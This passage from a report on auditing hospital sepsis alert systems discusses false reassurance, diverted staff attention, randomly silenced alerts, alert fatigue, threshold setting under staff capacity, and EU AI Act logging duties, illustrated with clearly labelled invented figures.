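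Waiting times also leave out patients who never got treatment, but the share of patients treated within three hours includes them in the denominator. The usual sepsis label misses cases that nobody suspected, so the analyst should also review a sample of deaths and transfers in which nobody ordered a culture or an antibiotic.

### When clinicians know that the software has abstained

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour et al., 2025) gives some reason to expect false reassurance. Selective prediction means hiding a model's output when it is likely to be wrong and telling the user that the model has abstained. Clinicians are then expected to decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed hospital patients and chose treatments in a user study.

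Without AI, the clinicians were right 66% of the time (95% confidence interval 56–75%). Their accuracy dropped to 56% (46–66%) when they saw wrong predictions, and recovered to 64% (54–73%) when the software abstained and hid those predictions. Abstaining therefore restored most of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kinds of mistakes clinicians made. Those who knew that the software had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians working without AI.

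If missed diagnoses go up while accuracy barely changes, wrong positive diagnoses must have gone down. The clinicians apparently took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong and became less willing to diagnose anything. On a ward, this could mean fewer needless antibiotics and more untreated infections, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the change.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to early-warning systems. The clinicians in the experiment received an explicit message and had to judge a case in front of them. A ward nurse gets no message when no alert fires, and her mistake may be that she doesn't look at the patient at all. The silence could affect her less, because she may not notice it, or more, because she has months to get used to the system. The closest match in a deployed system is COMPOSER in San Diego, which raises no alarm when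 it labels a patient "indeterminate". A nurse who sees only the missing alarm can't tell whether the software rated her patient as low risk or gave no rating.

### Attention drawn away by flagged patients

Unflagged patients can also wait longer because staff are busy with flagged ones. The nurse in this case may be just as worried about her patient as she would have been without the software, but the doctor she needs is at another bedside. Economists call this negative spillover. Mann (2023), in *Negative Spillover*, argues that it may have biased a range of medical trials, and gives four conditions for it:

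- Patients in both groups draw on the same staff, beds or appointments.
- Those resources are scarce.
- The intervention changes how much of them patients use.
- The outcome depends on getting them.

Mann discusses a trial that randomly assigned intensive care patients to the usual sepsis detection system, with or without machine-learning alerts. Deaths in hospital were more than 50% lower with the extra alerts. If the alerts drew nurses and doctors towards the alert group, the comparison group may have had worse care than usual, which would exaggerate the benefit. Suppose 20% of patients would die under the ordinary system, and shifting attention lowers this to 18% in the alert group but raises it to 22% in the comparison group. The death rate would be 4 percentage points lower with the alerts, although overall deaths had not changed. Giving everyone the alerts might then achieve nothing.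 Mann does not claim that this happened, and points out that spillover can also help the comparison group, for instance if prompt treatment leaves the unit with fewer very sick patients.

The RWJBarnabas hospitals meet at least two of the conditions. Flagged and unflagged patients shared a rapid response team, and activations rose. It is less clear whether the teams were stretched. If half of the 23,132 patients came after the rollout, there were about 1,400 extra activations, or 130 per hospital. Even if these all fell within six months, each hospital had less than one extra activation a day. Reviewing notifications that led to no visit would also have taken time, but diverting the rapid response teams seems unlikely to have done much harm. This estimate does not cover ward nurses, who also had alerts in the record.

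Mann suggests looking for spillover by comparing the control group's outcomes with a baseline from before the trial. In a trial of inducing labour at 39 weeks, the researchers had expected 3.5% of babies in the comparison group to have serious problems, based on earlier rates, but 5.4% did. Women in the induction group had spent longer in the labour ward, so women in the comparison group may have had less attention. The early estimate may also have been too low. For a hospital alert, either diverted attention or false reassurance could explain a worse result than the baseline, since both make unflagged patients wait.

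Timing can help distinguish diverted attention from false reassurance. Diverted attention should delay an unflagged patient's treatment only when someone nearby has an alert, while false reassurance can delay it even when no one does. Sick neighbours take up staff time even without alerts. To allow for this, the analyst can calculate scores for the period before the rollout and identify the hours when another patient would have triggered an alert. The figures below are again invented median times to treatment for unflagged cases.

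| Other patients on the ward | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None above the threshold | 3.0 hours | 3.3 hours | +0.3 |
| At least one above the threshold | 3.4 hours | 4.3 hours | +0.9 |

On the quiet wards, no alert was competing for the ward staff's attention, so the extra 0.3 hours fits false reassurance better than diverted attention. The further 0.6 hours on the other wards looks like diverted attention. The split isn't perfect, because a doctor may be away at an alert on another ward, and a patient may seem safer beside a flagged neighbour. The stage at which the delay occurs also helps distinguish the two explanations. Longer gaps between checks suggest false reassurance, whereas a long wait between a nurse's call and the doctor's arrival suggests that staff were busy elsewhere.

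Leisman and colleagues switched reminder pages on and off from week to week in a trial at Massachusetts General Hospital, and they planned an analysis that could pick up some of this. The trial enrolled 3,269 patients, according to the trial registry ISRCTN (2022), but the main analysis covered only the 1,377 close enough to a treatment deadline to generate a page. ISRCTN's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2021) also called for repeating the main analysis in everyone enrolled, including patients with no page.

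The plan's reason for this analysis was contamination, both between a doctor's patients and from one week to the next. The plan doesn't mention diverted attention, but the analysis is also relevant to it. Among patients who generated a page, those in the paging weeks did better by 8.5 percentage points. If the pages affected nobody else, the gap among all 3,269 patients should be about 3.6 points, because only 42% of them generated a page. A wider gap would suggest that doctors had also acted sooner for their other patients. A narrower gap could mean that the pages had diverted attention from those patients, or that doctors had kept up good habits in the weeks without pages.

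Analysing only the patients without a page would be less informative. Most of them had no page because their doctors had already ordered everything, so their compliance with the orders could hardly get worse. If paging diverted attention from other patients, more patients would run late and generate a page. In the paging weeks 670 patients generated one, compared with 707 in the other weeks. If enrolment was about equal, those are 41% and 43% of patients, so there is no sign of harm.

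The trial can't test for false reassurance in patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, because it enrolled only patients for whom a clinician had already said that sepsis was possible. It could reveal a narrower kind, in which doctors stop keeping track of deadlines because they expect a page to remind them. If that happened, doctors would leave more orders until the last hour in the paging weeks, and the reminders would appear to rescue treatment that they had helped to delay.

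## The cases compared, and a worked audit of one hospital's logs

What a study can detect depends on who received the alert, what the software recorded and which patients the researchers compared. The last column of the table gives the failure each comparison could reveal, whether or not the researchers found it.

| Case | Who received the alert | What the records held | Comparison | Failure it could detect |
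|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, Rochester | Clinicians on duty in intensive care | Time of each acknowledgement | Real icons and simulated pages | Unanswered alerts |
| Epic Sepsis Model, Michigan | Not part of the analysis | Scores and order times | Scores before and after the first order | Alerts that follow treatment |
| Michigan's children's hospital | The child's nurse | Alerts and completed screens | Two three-month periods | Repeats that look like refusals |
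| Johns Hopkins | Doctors and nurses, through an icon | Evaluations, dismissals and orders | High and low alert burden | Fatigue |
| San Diego | Emergency nurse | Nurse's answer, time of antibiotic | Before and after launch | Alerts that stop with the nurse |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | Scores, treatments and deaths | Hospitals with the programme and hospitals waiting for it | Lack of overall benefit |
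| MetroHealth | Pharmacist and track board | Times of alert, order and dose | Random display or silence | Lack of response |
| Stanford text pages | Crisis nurse and medical doctors | Times of alert and orders | Random page or silence | Lack of response |
| SCREEN | Ward nurses and doctors | Acknowledgements, tests, drugs, infections | Wards switched on in random order | Lack of response, harm from extra treatment |
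| Stanford deterioration alert | Nurse and doctor | Scores and escalations | Patients just above and below the threshold | Lack of effect near the threshold |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Scores, activations and deaths | Flagged and unflagged patients, before and after | Omission errors, if they caused deaths |

### Why responses differ between hospitals

Clinicians in Rochester acknowledged 3% of their sepsis icons, while those at Johns Hopkins eventually evaluated 89% of the patients an icon flagged. Both icons were passive, so the form of the display can't explain the difference. It may matter more whether one person is responsible for each alert. One person was responsible in the study by Dziadzko and colleagues, where every alert got an answer, but not in the study by Harrison and colleagues.

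*Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on choosing between prediction models, cites a survey in which critical care physicians in South Korea named false positives as their main worry about early-warning systems. The median respondent wanted at least 28.5% of alarms to be correct. The Johns Hopkins alert still got responses at 25% per patient, so the survey figure is better read as a preference than as a point below which doctors stop responding.

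Timing seems to matter at least as much. Stanford's text pages led to no extra antibiotics, but about two-thirds of the patients were already on broad-spectrum drugs. The reminder pages in Leisman's trial went out only when orders were still missing, and they raised timely completion by 8.5 percentage points.

An alert also needs someone free to act on it. MetroHealth had a pharmacist to help get the antibiotic to the patient faster, and WellSpan's gains faded once its response nurses took on other duties.

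These hospitals differ in delivery, accuracy, timing and staffing all at once, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. A hospital that wants to know how its own staff respond has to examine its own logs.

### An invented hospital with 2,000 alerts

Suppose a hospital's software silences half of its sepsis alerts at random. The analyst keeps each patient's first alert and removes patients who already had an antibiotic order, which leaves 1,000 displayed and 1,000 silent alerts. Reviewers who don't know which alerts were displayed judge that 100 patients in each group had sepsis. For simplicity, none of the other patients has any infection.

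| New antibiotic within 3 hours | Displayed | Silent | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 points (1.3 to 28.7) |
| False alerts | 180 of 900 (20%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 5 points (1.5 to 8.5) |
| All alerts | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 6 points (2.4 to 9.6) |

A dashboard would show that staff responded to 24% of alerts. But they also treated 18% of the patients whose alerts nobody saw, so the excess response is only 6 percentage points, or 60 courses of antibiotics. Of these, 15 went to patients with sepsis and 45 to patients without an infection.

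The alert raised the treatment rate by 15 percentage points among true alerts and by 5 among false ones, so staff were evidently using some judgement. False alerts still account for most of the extra courses of treatment because there are nine times as many of them.

The analyst can't tell which 45 of the 180 treated patients with false alerts would have gone without antibiotics if the alert had been silent. The test can therefore estimate how many commission errors the hospital likely had, but it can't identify the doctors who made them.

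The 45 needless courses were worthwhile if prompt treatment of one septic patient prevents more than three times the harm that one needless course causes, which is more likely for sicker patients, such as those in shock. The split between 15 and 45 depends on the reviewers' labels, but the total of 60 does not.

### True alerts at low and high burden

To test for fatigue, the analyst splits the 200 true alerts by how many alerts the unit's staff had seen in the previous 24 hours.

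| True alerts | Displayed, treated within 3 hours | Silent, treated within 3 hours | Excess response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low burden | 34 of 50 (68%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 22 points |
| High burden | 26 of 50 (52%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 8 points |

An analyst with only the displayed alerts would see treatment fall by 16 points as burden rises. Treatment after silent alerts also fell by 2 points, perhaps because staff were busier, so the excess response fell by 14 points.

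That looks like a large effect, but it rests on four groups of 50 patients. The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of all four treatment rates:

$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}\approx 0.139$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of patients treated in group $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of patients in that group. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −13 to 41 percentage points. The data are consistent with severe fatigue, no fatigue, or a somewhat better response at high burden, so they don't establish that fatigue occurred.

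A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true 14-point gap would need nearly eight times as many alerts, roughly 7,700 displayed and 7,700 silent. All of these intervals also assume that alerts are independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Even a clear gap could be due to workload. Silent alerts show how busy shifts affect the treatment that staff would give anyway, but not whether busy staff have less time to answer the alerts they see. The analyst can compare shifts with similar staffing and similarly ill patients, and can use random silencing as a further check. For example, the software might compute ten alerts for a unit on each of two days, and staff might by chance see seven of them on one day and three on the other. The unit would have had about as many sick patients on both days, so a weaker response after the day with seven would suggest that the alerts themselves were the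 cause. This comparison doesn't fully rule out workload, because displayed alerts create some work, and it needs even more data than the simple split.

### Sepsis cases with no alert

The analyst looks for omission errors among patients who had sepsis but whose scores never reached the threshold, which puts them in neither group.

Before the system went live, unflagged patients with sepsis at the invented hospital waited an average of 3.0 hours for antibiotics, measured from their first abnormal vital sign. Afterwards they waited 3.6 hours. At comparison hospitals without an alert system, the average went from 3.0 to 3.1 hours over the same period. The excess delay is therefore

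$$(3.6-3.0)-(3.1-3.0)=0.5\text{ hours}$$

If each of the four averages came from 80 patients, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.8 to 1.8 hours, which is too wide to establish harm. The result would still justify a closer look at the gaps between vital-sign checks and at how long doctors take to arrive after a call, because a half-hour delay, if real, would affect patients the software had already missed.

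### The fields to log and the order of the tests

The order of the tests matters because each one depends on data that earlier steps cleaned or labelled. For example, an analyst who splits alerts by burden before grouping repeats can mistake repeated alerts from one unfinished form for fatigue.

| Step | Log fields needed | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group repeats into episodes | Patient, alert type, time fired, reason for each return, suppression rule | One request counted as several refusals |
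| 2. Check delivery | Recipient, form of display, time displayed, failed messages, chart openings | Nobody saw the alert |
| 3. Check the order of events | Times of culture, lactate and antibiotic orders | Staff had already acted |
| 4. Compare displayed and silent alerts | Random assignment, times of orders and doses | Staff would have acted anyway |
| 5. Separate true from false alerts | Reviewers' verdicts on infection, sepsis and shock | Staff rightly dismissed wrong alerts |
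| 6. Compare high and low burden | Earlier alerts per clinician and unit, rosters, patients per nurse | Busy shifts slowed everyone down |
| 7. Follow unflagged cases | Full score history, times of vital signs, the same data from other hospitals | Sepsis care changed everywhere |

The second step should describe the displayed alerts without removing any, because dropping the unopened ones would undo the randomisation. Each log row should also include the software version and the threshold in force at the time, because changing either alters the mix of patients.

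A hospital that can't silence alerts has to replace the fourth step with a weaker comparison, such as before and after launch, and record what else it introduced at the same time. The emergency department in *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* launched its alert together with an order set, an education campaign and weekly text messages to doctors about the part of the sepsis bundle they completed least often. Any of these could have changed treatment without the alert.

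### Chart review, interviews and rankings

Auditors need to review charts as well as logs when the answer depends on whether the patient was infected or whether waiting was reasonable. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes a workable procedure. Fifteen physicians assessed 222 alerts about the care of heart-surgery patients, with three physicians judging each alert and the majority view taken as the result. They said separately whether the alert was useful and whether they would act on it. An audit should keep these two judgments separate, since a doctor may find an alert useful because it prompts a second look and still decide to do nothing.

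If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The mistakes won't be fully independent, because all three reviewers read the same notes. In the invented hospital, three reviews for each of the 420 treated patients would take 1,260 readings, or 84 for each of 15 reviewers. Reviewers should also judge at least a random sample of the untreated patients, or the audit will miss infections that nobody treated.

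Interviews help when the log shows what happened but not why. A nurse who closes a pop-up in one second may have just left the patient's bedside, or may no longer read pop-ups. Interviews about particular alerts work best within a day or two, while staff still remember the alerts. Staff should also describe huddles and phone calls that left no record.

Staff will be less candid in interviews and in the log if the hospital ranks them by their responses. A doctor can raise an acknowledgement rate by clicking sooner and a test rate by ordering unnecessary lactates. A nurse who would have chosen "no infection suspected" may choose "will notify MD" to be safe. If acknowledgements rise from 70% to 95% after the hospital publishes a ranking, while the excess response stays at 6 points, staff have probably changed what they record but not how they treat patients. Ranking doctors by how often they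 give antibiotics after alerts would be worse, because it would reward them for treating uninfected patients.

The rankings would also be mostly noise. A doctor who promptly treats 60% of true alerts on average could easily treat anywhere from three to nine promptly out of ten. The invented hospital displayed only 100 true alerts, so with 40 doctors each would have had two or three. Results for whole units are more stable and give individuals less reason to change what they record, though staff in a unit under pressure can still do so. A hospital should also keep the audit separate from disciplinary decisions and tell staff this.

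### Using the measured response to set the threshold

Hospitals usually choose an alert threshold to meet an accuracy target, such as catching 80% of sepsis cases. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, argue that the choice should also depend on how many patients staff can see and how much an alert changes what they do. They studied a workflow that the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian was considering. A physician assistant would monitor about 200 patients per shift and check on those with high scores and those colleagues mentioned.

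In their model, a share $p_0$ of patients would need a check even without alerts, and an alert raises a patient's chance of a check by $\Delta$. The assistant can make at most $M$ checks among $N$ patients, and picks at random when more patients need a check than there is time for. The best share of patients to flag is then approximately

$$f^*=\max\left(f_s,\ \frac{M/N-p_0}{\Delta}\right)$$

The first term, $f_s$, is the share that gives the highest average risk of sepsis among the patients who need a check. The second term is the share that produces just enough checks to fill the assistant's time, and it has to lie between 0 and 1. The first term matters when time is short, because some alerts still help even if requests from colleagues would fill the whole shift. They move checks towards patients at higher risk. Too many alerts would add low-risk patients who crowd out those at higher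 risk, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

For Epic's second version, they calculated $f_s$ as 8%, or 16 of the 200 patients. They assumed that $p_0$ is 10% and that an alert raises the chance of a check to 60%, so $\Delta$ is 50 points. If the assistant has time for 20 checks, the best policy is to flag those 16 patients. With time for 40 checks, it is to flag 40 patients:

$$\frac{40/200-0.1}{0.5}=0.2$$

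About 24 of the 40 with an alert would then get a check, as would 16 of the 160 without one, which fills the 40 places.

Chan and colleagues simulated shifts with records from 85,160 encounters at eight of the system's hospitals. They counted how many of the patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours were checked in time. Fixed cutoffs that always flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients led to up to 40% fewer of these timely checks than the best threshold. A hospital would need about two-thirds more staff time to make up a 40% loss.

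The choice of model also depended on capacity. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more cases than Epic's, which had an AUROC of 0.826. The AUROC gives equal weight to every possible threshold, including those the hospital would never use.

These results show that capacity can matter a lot, but the 10% and 60% came from consulting a clinician at the hospital, not from logs. A hospital could estimate both numbers by using silent alerts. The check rate after displayed alerts minus the rate after silent ones gives $\Delta$, and the rate among patients without a displayed alert gives $p_0$. The hospital should measure bedside checks directly, because many checks rightly end without treatment, so the invented hospital's 6-point excess in antibiotics can't stand in for $\Delta$.

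In the audit, the two values also appear to differ between patients. Staff at the invented hospital treated 45% of patients with silent true alerts but only 15% of those with silent false ones, and displaying the alert added 15 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. In Chan and colleagues' extended model, the best policy is to flag fewer people if patients at higher risk are more likely to get attention anyway, or if alerts have a larger effect on them.

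Fatigue is a more serious problem for the model, which treats $\Delta$ as unaffected by the number of alerts. Suppose the assistant has time for 40 checks, $p_0$ is 10%, and the logs show that an alert raises the chance of a check by only 20 points. Flagging 40 patients then produces about 28 checks, leaving time for 12 more. To fill that time, the formula gives a flagged share of 50%, or 100 patients. But if so many alerts wear the assistant down and $\Delta$ drops to 10 points, the total rises only to 30, a gain of two checks for 60 more alerts per shift.

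A weak response therefore doesn't always justify sending more alerts. The hospital should first find out whether alerts reach the right person in time, then change the threshold in small steps and measure the excess response again after each step. It also has to count needless treatment separately, because the only harm from a false alert in this model is the time it takes up. A hospital with the invented audit's 45 needless courses of treatment might reasonably choose a higher threshold than the formula gives.

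### Logs and automation bias under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment currently falls into at least class IIa of the EU's device rules, as AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains. A proposed revision would move some software for less serious conditions into class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. Sepsis alerts would probably stay in a higher class because sepsis is so dangerous.

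The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer") to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. The hospital must also monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and inform staff and their representatives before using it at work.

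Six months of logs would not be enough for most of the tests above. The fatigue test at the invented hospital needed about 15,400 alerts, and the test for omission errors needs scores from before and after launch. The duty also covers only the system's own logs, so a hospital could comply and still delete the rosters and chart-access records that show who was working and who opened the chart.

The Act mentions overreliance explicitly, but makes it mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and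 that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. An excess-response test would at least give a hospital evidence of what its staff do, which a training certificate doesn't provide.

None of these duties applies to hospital alerts yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, which include medical devices, as the law firm CMS notes. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, including the one on automation bias but not the deployer's duty to keep logs. Systems of a type already on the market before the deadline get a grace period for as long as their design doesn't change significantly, so some older sepsis models may stay outside these rules beyond 2028.
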